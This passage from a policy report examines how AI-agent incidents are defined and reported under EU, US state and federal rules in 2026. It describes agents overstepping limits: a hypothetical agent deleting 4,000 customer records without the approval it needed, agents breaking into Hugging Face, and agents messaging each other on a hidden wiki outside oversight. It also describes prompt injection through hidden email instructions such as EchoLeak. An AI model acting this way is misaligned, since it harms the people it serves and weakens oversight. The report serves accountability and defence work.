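Ten agents showed users their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions, and six showed only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, had none, even though they act without supervision.

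For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. The developers of only seven agents published the stable names and internet addresses that a website would need to recognise those agents.

These figures describe public documents rather than the agents' behaviour, since the researchers ran no tests. An empty field means they found no information, and the company may have tested or monitored its agent without saying so. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey predates Muse and Dots, so it can't show whether the consumer agents that spread fastest in 2026 are better documented. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require disclosure in a set format.

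## What counts as an incident and what a report contains

A reporting rule has to specify which events it covers before it can specify what a report should contain. Existing definitions of an incident disagree even about simple cases, partly because they serve different purposes. People who run a public database want many examples to learn from, while legislators tend to keep a definition narrow because they attach duties and fines to it.

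### Six definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, property, communities or the environment. Disrupting critical infrastructure also counts, as does violating human rights or breaking laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. If an event could plausibly lead to an incident, the OECD calls it a "hazard". The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly, to include any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment.

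Sidhu and colleagues point out that recent laws define narrower categories but leave the general word "incident" undefined. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

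California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of New York's law set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

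*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the US government's current term. Under this guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and so undermines its operator's limits or oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

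| Definition | Requires actual harm? | Includes near misses? | Includes testing? | Includes actions an attacker caused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes | No, these are "hazards" | Yes, if harm results | Yes, if harm results |
| AI Incident Database "incident" | No | Yes | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes, of a listed kind | No | Not ruled out | Yes, if a listed harm results |
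| California "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Only that deception | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to provoke | Partly: weight theft or tampering that leads to death or injury, and catastrophic harm |
| US "control incident" | No | No, these have their own term | Yes | No |
| US "control near-miss" | No | Yes, of a control incident | Yes | No |

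The US guidance defines "near miss" differently from other sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term in its usual sense of narrowly avoided harm. If an agent under test breaks into another company's server but damages nothing, that is a near miss in the usual sense but a control incident under the US guidance. A near miss under the US guidance would be an agent trying to leave its sandbox and failing. Adding up near misses from both kinds of source would therefore mix events of very different seriousness.

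The definitions in the table can be broader than the duties based on them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, and most office agents probably do not qualify. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breakout was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

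### Four versions of one deletion

Suppose the clerk asks the firm's agent to merge duplicate entries in the customer list. The firm's settings require approval for any deletion, but the agent deletes all 4,000 customer records without asking. A technician restores them from a backup, and the office loses an afternoon's work.

This is a control incident if the deletion counts as "significant". Under the US guidance, organisations should set their own severity scores, and a common scale is left for future work. The AI Incident Database could list the event as a near harm. Under the OECD's definition, it is an incident if a temporary loss of data counts as harm to property, and otherwise a hazard. It is not a critical safety incident in California, because nobody was hurt, the risk was not catastrophic and the agent did not deceive its developer. It is probably not a serious incident in the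 EU either, though a lawyer might argue that it falls under the clause on fundamental rights. That clause does not contain the word "serious", unlike the clauses on health, infrastructure and property, and losing personal data, even briefly, might breach data-protection law.

Now suppose the agent deleted the records because of a hidden instruction in an email. The US guidance counts an attacker's instruction as an instruction, so the event becomes a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its data is the target rather than the source of the problem. The other definitions give the same answers as before, because they depend on the harm rather than on who prompted the agent.

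The American distinction is useful because an agent that obeys forged instructions needs different repairs from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But on the afternoon of the deletion, the clerk cannot tell the two cases apart, and neither can the firm until someone has read the activity log. A broader category would work better for a first report. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses one that includes attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

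In a third version, a faulty update, not a hidden email, causes the same deletion at 5,000 firms, all of which restore their records. If each firm loses £400 of staff time, the total is £2 million. No single firm has suffered serious harm to its property, but the combined loss might count as serious harm, and the EU definition does not specify whether to add the losses together.

It is also unclear whether to count this fault as one incident or 5,000, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The choice can change the apparent trend. If a database had recorded 200 unrelated incidents that year, counting each affected firm would raise the total to 5,200, while counting the fault once would raise it to 201. The higher total could make one bad update look like a general decline in safety, but the lower one gives this fault the same weight as one that affected a single firm.

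A database could avoid both errors by recording the fault once, along with the number of deployments it affected. Someone would first have to recognise that the reports concern the same fault, which is one reason Ezell and colleagues want every report to include the exact model and system version. Version numbers would not always be enough, because builders may use the same model with different scaffolding, and only some of their agents may have the fault.

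Finally, suppose the agent works for a hospital and deletes the records its medication system depends on, which stops the system for six hours. The OECD's definition covers this if the system counts as critical infrastructure. The EU's clause on infrastructure requires a serious and irreversible disruption, so it might not apply if the hospital restores the system. The EU's clause on health would apply if a patient died or suffered serious harm as a result. In California, the event would qualify if it caused an injury and counted as loss of control of a frontier model. Without an injury, it would probably not qualify there.

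The agent did the same thing at the office and the hospital. Whether either law covers the event depends largely on the patients and the backup, which are weak evidence of how likely the agent is to do it again. The US definition is better for learning how agents behave, but it is worse than the legal definitions for finding the events that hurt people most.

### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into system flaws, problems in the context and processing errors. This division draws on "human factors" investigations in fields such as aviation, which trace an accident back from an individual's error to the conditions and organisational decisions behind it.

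System factors are problems in how people built the agent, and they persist from one use to the next. They include faults in the training data, learning method, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or false information on a webpage. Cognitive errors, Ezell and colleagues' name for processing errors, are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to sort visible faults and suggest what to check, without assuming that agents think like people. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

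Each possible cause of the office deletion would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | Type | Records to check | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made the agent less likely to ask for approval | System | Change log; a rerun of the task on both versions | Only the new version skips the approval |
| The scaffolding left out the approval rule | System | Scaffolding log | The rule is missing from the text sent to the model |
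| The task was unclear | Contextual | Clerk's prompt | The prompt does not explain what counts as a duplicate |
| The agent had too much access | Contextual | Tool documentation and permissions | Its account could delete the whole list |
| An email contained a hidden instruction | Contextual | Copies of everything the agent read | The instruction appears shortly before the deletion |
| The agent mistook different customers for duplicates | Cognitive (understanding) | Reasoning text | It treats a shared surname as proof of a match |
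| The agent made the right choice but sent the wrong command | Cognitive (action) | Reasoning text and tool calls | The reasoning refers to duplicates, but the command covers every record |

Several causes can combine, so an investigator should test them all. If the investigator stopped after finding that the agent had misread the task, the agent would still be able to delete the whole list.

The model's reasoning text helps investigators test for all three types of cause, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They should therefore compare it with the tool calls and, if possible, rerun the task. A rerun requires the same model version, scaffolding and settings, which the developer may have replaced by then.

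Even the developer may struggle to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

Outsiders have much less information. Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Public information shows that the scaffolding stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. But investigators would need the activity log and reasoning text to tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, they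 would also need records of its defences before and after the change.

### What a report on an agent should contain

An ordinary security report typically describes an attacker who exploits a weakness in a system and harms the organisation that runs it. This leaves out much of what matters when an agent takes many steps and chooses its own tools. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what else a report should include. They concentrated on attacks, but suggest that the same description of an agent could help with other incidents, such as the breakouts of 2026. Applied to the office deletion, their main additions are:

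- What the agent read from and wrote to its memory. A false note that someone planted in July could cause a deletion in October.
- How much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent actually had at the time. The firm may require approval for deletions, but the clerk may have clicked "always allow" weeks earlier.
- Which tools the agent could use and which it did use, with the exact commands and responses. An agent with access to twenty tools may have used only two.
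- Whose permissions the agent used, and who gave it the task. It may have used the clerk's account or its own, and the request may have passed through another agent.
- Which other agents took part, and what messages they exchanged. Each may have worked as intended while their interaction caused the failure.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want a full record of the text the model received, stored so that any change can be detected, because a manipulated instruction may exist only briefly. They describe their list as preliminary and leave open which items should be mandatory.

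A small firm could not supply all this on the day of the deletion. Sidhu and colleagues propose a shorter first report, with details to follow. This first report would identify the system, describe what happened and who was affected, and list suspected causes. The reporter would mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The firm could then report the deletion that evening, even if it did not yet know about the hidden email, and the builder could add technical details later.

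Much of the evidence should stay out of the report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log, while developers and deployers keep the full log for investigators. The office's log would contain the customer records that the agent deleted, so attaching it to a report could leak data that had only been lost temporarily. Pustozerova and colleagues' list includes authentication tokens, which can work like passwords. A report should identify such a token without reproducing it.

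Attackers can also exploit the reporting system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could cause an incident at a company that has to report it, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. An attacker who knows what reports contain could also design an attack that leaves no trace in them. If another agent reads the reports, hidden instructions in one could make that agent disclose the others.

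Publishing only totals does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents in a category only once that category has five reports. A company that suspects a competitor of hiding an incident could file four false reports in that category. If the category then appears, someone has filed a real one. The regulator could make this harder by checking who files each report.

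Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. This protects privacy but can hide the unusual details that help people recognise a new kind of failure. It would be better to publish the broad categories and let investigators see the detailed descriptions.

### Whether to include near misses

Near misses can give earlier warning because they are far more common than serious harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

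Suppose a provider's agents cause one serious loss and 300 near misses a year, and an update then doubles the risk of both. Two serious losses in a year could easily be bad luck. But near misses would rise from about 25 a month to 50, and if near misses occur independently, a rise that large would almost never happen by chance. The provider could notice the change within a month, possibly before another serious loss.

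This works only if near misses and serious losses have similar causes. A forged invoice that passes every check causes a loss with no earlier near miss. An agent may also attempt more forbidden deletions while a permission check blocks them all, so near misses rise but losses do not. The hospital figures may not apply to agents.

Leaving out near misses also has drawbacks. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's duty to report under Article 73 depends on harm, not on whether an attacker has compromised a system. A weakness like EchoLeak therefore need not be reported under Article 73 until someone suffers a listed harm. Sidhu and colleagues write that some researchers favour reporting all incidents because harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total, as the deletions at 5,000 firms might be.

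The main objection is volume. If software blocked one in 100,000 of the 200 million daily actions in the earlier monitoring example, it would generate 2,000 possible near misses a day, or 730,000 a year. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can flood a reporting system with reports of little use, and that product complaints can crowd out safety problems.

Near misses are also hard to define, because someone has to judge what could have happened. Wei and Heim give examples of companies using unclear or incomplete rules to avoid reporting. When US rules left it unclear which safety defects carmakers had to document for the regulator, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts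 in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The objection about volume is much weaker if companies count most near misses instead of writing a report on each. A provider could send monthly totals of blocked deletions and stopped payments, along with the number of tasks its agents attempted. A thousand deletions blocked by the same permission check could be one line in those totals. The provider would write full reports only on near misses that were of a new kind or could have caused serious harm. The office deletion would deserve a full report, because only the backup prevented a lasting loss.

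## Laws that require incident reports

The deletion of 4,000 customer records deserves a full report, but AI laws probably wouldn't require one. The main reporting duties specific to AI come from two articles of the EU AI Act and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. These duties fall almost entirely on companies that develop frontier models or sell high-risk systems, and they apply to harms far more serious than the loss of an afternoon's work.

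| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority or EU AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on national law | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
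| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

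### Deadlines and penalties

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) quotes the deadline as "without undue delay", which doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines for its signatories, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

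The three American laws all require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. They define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, according to another firm, McGuireWoods (2025).

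The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second condition, a developer could delay its deadline by keeping its investigation open. The first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later.

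Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

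If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois require any company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents, but they can fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so.

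None of the state laws requires a developer to notify the person or organisation its agent harmed. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia after its security team had documented the Medicare breach. Even if the breach had qualified for reporting in California, OpenAI would have had to tell only the state within 15 days, at least two weeks before it warned Services Australia. New York's office may forward reports to other government bodies but does not have to.

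The public will learn little from individual reports. New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws and will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information each year, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. California's yearly summaries begin in 2027. Until the first one appears, the public cannot tell how many reports, if any, the state received in the law's first year.

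### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 may be the most relevant of these provisions to agents in use because it covers complete AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably would not.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the amendments kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 73 has no separate date, so it formally applies from that date.

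But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the new *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably has no systems to apply to. If a company's hiring agent caused serious harm in 2026, the company would nominally have a duty to report it, but would have a good argument that the duty doesn't apply because the agent is not yet legally high-risk.

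Article 26 requires a deployer who identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. This is the clearest duty that any of the four laws places on organisations that deploy agents, but it is also delayed until at least December 2027.

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs (Council of the EU, 2026). In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities they needed, according to the trade publication Forkast. The Commission had also not finished its guidance on Article 73 by July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had issued a reporting template for general-purpose models the previous November.

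A company that put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same type without new obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. Agent builders often replace models and add tools, so they may not keep this exemption for long. That depends largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

Once Article 73 takes practical effect, where a report goes will depend on who made the model. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that made both the model and the agent will usually report to the AI Office, which must then promptly inform the authority in the company's home country. Other providers will report to national authorities. Suppose three builders sell hiring agents in three countries, all based on the same faulty model, and the model's developer also sells a hiring agent.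 The builders' reports would go to three national authorities and the developer's to the AI Office, so someone would have to compare all four to see the common cause.

### How the laws handled the 2026 breakouts

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but state officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in essentially the same way, so the attack probably would not have required a report there either. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met it.

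OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to. Herbosch considers the attack reportable. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki into the legal definition because agents filling a dormant website with messages is far from serious harm to property.

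A company may have good reasons to report an event below the threshold. The code of practice states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of its duties would have looked bad. Voluntary reports are useful, but they depend on a company's circumstances, and another developer with the same facts could lawfully decide not to report.

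The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. Hennis points out that one monitoring method in the code is to search public forums for patterns of use. That method could have found the agents on the wiki, but the code lists it only as an option.

The Commission had taken no formal enforcement step against either company by early December. In September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that officials were examining OpenAI's filing on the wiki. By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web (October 2026). Fischer and Presta call the AI Office's October action on the Hugging Face attack an investigation, but the Commission had not yet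 opened a formal one. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

Such a case could settle whether the Act covers breakouts during testing. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this testing outside the Act. If they are right, a developer would not have to report a prototype's break-in at Hugging Face, even if it would have to report a released agent's break-in that did the same damage.

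### Agents and companies the laws miss

The American laws depend on how much computing power went into a model, which is becoming a poor guide to what the model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to an Anthropic clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The New York and Illinois laws also count reinforcement learning, so many of these models probably fall below the threshold in those laws.

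A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents that involve its frontier models. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If a model of that size caused an injury while running an agent, its developer might not have to report the injury in any of the three states.

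Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the link between computing power and a model's ability has weakened. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, used 90–99% of training computing power. Developers now also improve models through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and through synthetic data. Rules often don't count the computing power these methods use. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models, but it has the same weakness.

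Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. A small model with access to a bank account would then matter more than a large one that only answers questions. This fits the risks of agents better than training compute does, but it is harder to apply because a user can change an agent's autonomy with one click, whereas a developer can calculate training compute before releasing a model.

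Even when a law covers the model, the company that must report an incident may not know about it. Suppose a hospital's agent runs on a frontier model, ignores its limits and changes a patient's prescription, and the patient is injured. New York's law requires the model's developer to report this within 72 hours of learning enough about it, but doesn't require the hospital or the builder that supplied the agent to tell the developer or the state. The hospital may know what happened from the first day, but if neither it nor the builder tells the developer, the 72-hour period never starts.

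The reporting gap is widest for agents that people run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, its models might be too small for the American laws to cover. Even if they were large enough, their developers would probably learn of the attack from the news. None of the three state laws would require the person running the agents to report it, and someone who released a worm on purpose would be unlikely to do so anyway.

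### Duties under general laws

Older laws cover some of these cases because they depend on what happened rather than on whether AI was involved. They apply to a two-person firm as well as to OpenAI, whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

All 50 US states require companies to notify people about breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If an American firm's agent emailed a list of customers' names and bank details to a stranger, the firm would probably have to tell those customers, regardless of the model's size.

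Critical infrastructure has separate rules. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in sectors such as energy and health to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. If a deletion by an agent stopped a hospital's medication system for six hours, the hospital would probably have to report it, even if the AI Act's clause on infrastructure did not apply.

Product-safety law matters most when an agent controls a physical device. The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report a defect immediately if it could create a substantial hazard. If a fault let a built-in agent switch on an empty oven, the oven's maker would probably have to report it. The law would be much harder to apply to an agent that only sends emails.

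Financial rules require companies listed on US stock markets to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If an attacker used a retailer's agents to shut down its online shop for a week, the retailer would probably have to disclose it. The £840 that an accounts office paid to a forger would not be material to any listed company.

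These laws leave large gaps. Merken and Scarcella write that a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in testing if it caused no data breach, consumer harm or investor loss and no sector's rules apply. Most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so breach laws would not have covered them. The US law against computer hacking does not fill the gap, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a system without permission, and an agent may have acted without anyone intending it.

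Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, even though the White House has demanded that developers disclose incidents involving government systems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about its safety, for example by hiding known security weaknesses. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would make developers report attempts to evade human oversight.

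General laws are also a poor way to learn about agents. The firm that leaked its customers' details might tell them that an email went to the wrong address, and the hospital might report a software failure. Both reports could be accurate and meet their legal purpose, yet a researcher who read them would not know that agents had caused the incidents. Adding a standard question to existing forms, asking whether an AI agent was involved and which model it used, would make these reports much more useful and cost less than creating a new reporting duty.

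### The case for narrow rules

Supporters of narrow reporting laws worry about the burden on companies. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, calling its requirements too "stringent". Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* recounts that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had said the bill would "threaten growth" and drive engineers out of the state. But that bill also set testing rules and required a way to shut models down. Concern about burden is a much weaker objection to requiring a short statement after someone has been injured.

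A better argument for requiring reports of injuries, rather than of events that could have caused them, is that injuries are easier to recognise, and a company with 72 hours to report needs to know quickly whether it has a duty. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then brought the law closer to California's. Similar rules across states also save a developer from having to classify the same event differently in each one.

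Small agencies could also receive more reports than they can handle. If one provider reported all 2,000 daily near misses from the earlier example, and an official could read twenty reports a day, the agency would need 100 officials for that provider alone. New York has partly addressed the cost by making large developers pay for the office that administers its law. Funded agencies still need time to build expertise, however, and most EU countries had not even finished naming their authorities by mid-2026.

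Another argument is that detailed rules would be premature while agents are changing so quickly and common standards are missing. California has planned for revisions. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains that, from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year. The legislature could then widen the law as evidence accumulates. But incident reports are one of the main sources of that evidence, and if even the Hugging Face attack does not require one, the state will have few reports from which to learn where the threshold should be.

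The worry about volume applies mainly to lowering the threshold for harm, and much less to requiring more organisations to report. If New York kept its current threshold but extended the duty to hospitals, banks and other organisations that deploy agents, it would receive few extra reports, because agents rarely kill or injure anyone. But the hospital, which knew about the injured patient first, would have to report the injury to the state.

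Extending the duty would still require thousands of organisations to learn about a law that most of them would never use. The hospital also might not know whether its agent runs on a frontier model, but the state could let deployers report the harm and leave the developer to identify the model. A legal duty would be very hard to enforce against private individuals with agents on their laptops, so authorities would have to rely on reports from victims and bystanders.

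The New York and Illinois laws make a small start on this by requiring the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The hospital or the patient's family could therefore file a report even if the developer never learned of the injury. However, officials must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review one from the public.

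## Oversight bodies and voluntary reporting schemes

New York and Illinois will give the public a place to report the worst incidents. But no law requires anyone to report most failures, and the bodies that might receive those reports depend on people submitting them voluntarily. The table lists the main bodies, excluding the authorities named in the reporting laws.

| Body | Who runs it | What it receives | From whom | Can it compel a report? | Does it publish? |
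|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | The White House | Disclosures of incidents | AI companies | Says reporting is "not optional", but has named no penalty | Occasional statements |
| NIST | US Department of Commerce | Comments and workshop contributions | Companies, researchers, agencies | No | Guidance and workshop findings |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group | Confidential reports of incidents and near misses | Its members | Only if members agree to its rules | Recommendations; members would publish their own reports |
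| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Links to published accounts, mostly news | Anyone | No | Every accepted incident |
| AIAAIC | An independent public-interest group | Links to published accounts | Anyone | No | Every accepted entry |
| OECD incident monitor | OECD | News articles that its software collects | News outlets | No | Every event it identifies |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Access to models for testing | Developers, by agreement | No | Selected findings |

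### The White House's demand for disclosure

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. The White House has since called the accord a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions rather than enforceable duties.

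President Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. Daws (2026) explains in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, such a body can fine its member brokers. An AI body with similar powers would be stronger than anything in the table, but nobody has created one.

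The task force made its first demand on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications that one of its models had filed. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this the task force's first "action". The full statement, published by Curi and colleagues, requires all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm, and work with the affected organisations to prevent a repeat. The task force also told Anthropic that it expected the company to be fully transparent with those organisations and the public, and to help any Americans who had been harmed. These demands go further than the state laws do on notifying victims.

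The statement leaves out most of what a company would need to comply. It doesn't define an incident, list what a report should contain or set a penalty. It also doesn't define "immediately". Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, at least eight days before it told the State Department, and a company acting in good faith could spend that long working out what its model had done. It is also unclear who counts as an AI company. A hospital that deploys an agent probably doesn't, and the small firm that wrote the agent's scaffolding might not think of itself as one.

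At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports a time limit that would expire in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

The evidence for what happened next is weaker. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the news page of the software company Emergent, describes a closed meeting in November at which the force advised federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The advice would last at least 12 months. Michael was then still discussing standard reporting procedures with the companies. The post dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November,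 a Saturday, so its details need confirmation.

If the account is right, the force moved within five weeks from threatening companies that stay silent to protecting those that report. The protection would be limited, because advice to federal agencies does not bind the states. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, days after the meeting. The force has political influence, and its co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission. But no clear federal reporting law backs its demand, so a company that ignored it would for now mainly risk the government's displeasure.

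### Ten practices for training and testing

NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents the day after Michael got the job. It consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of the practices correspond to something that went wrong in the summer's breakouts.

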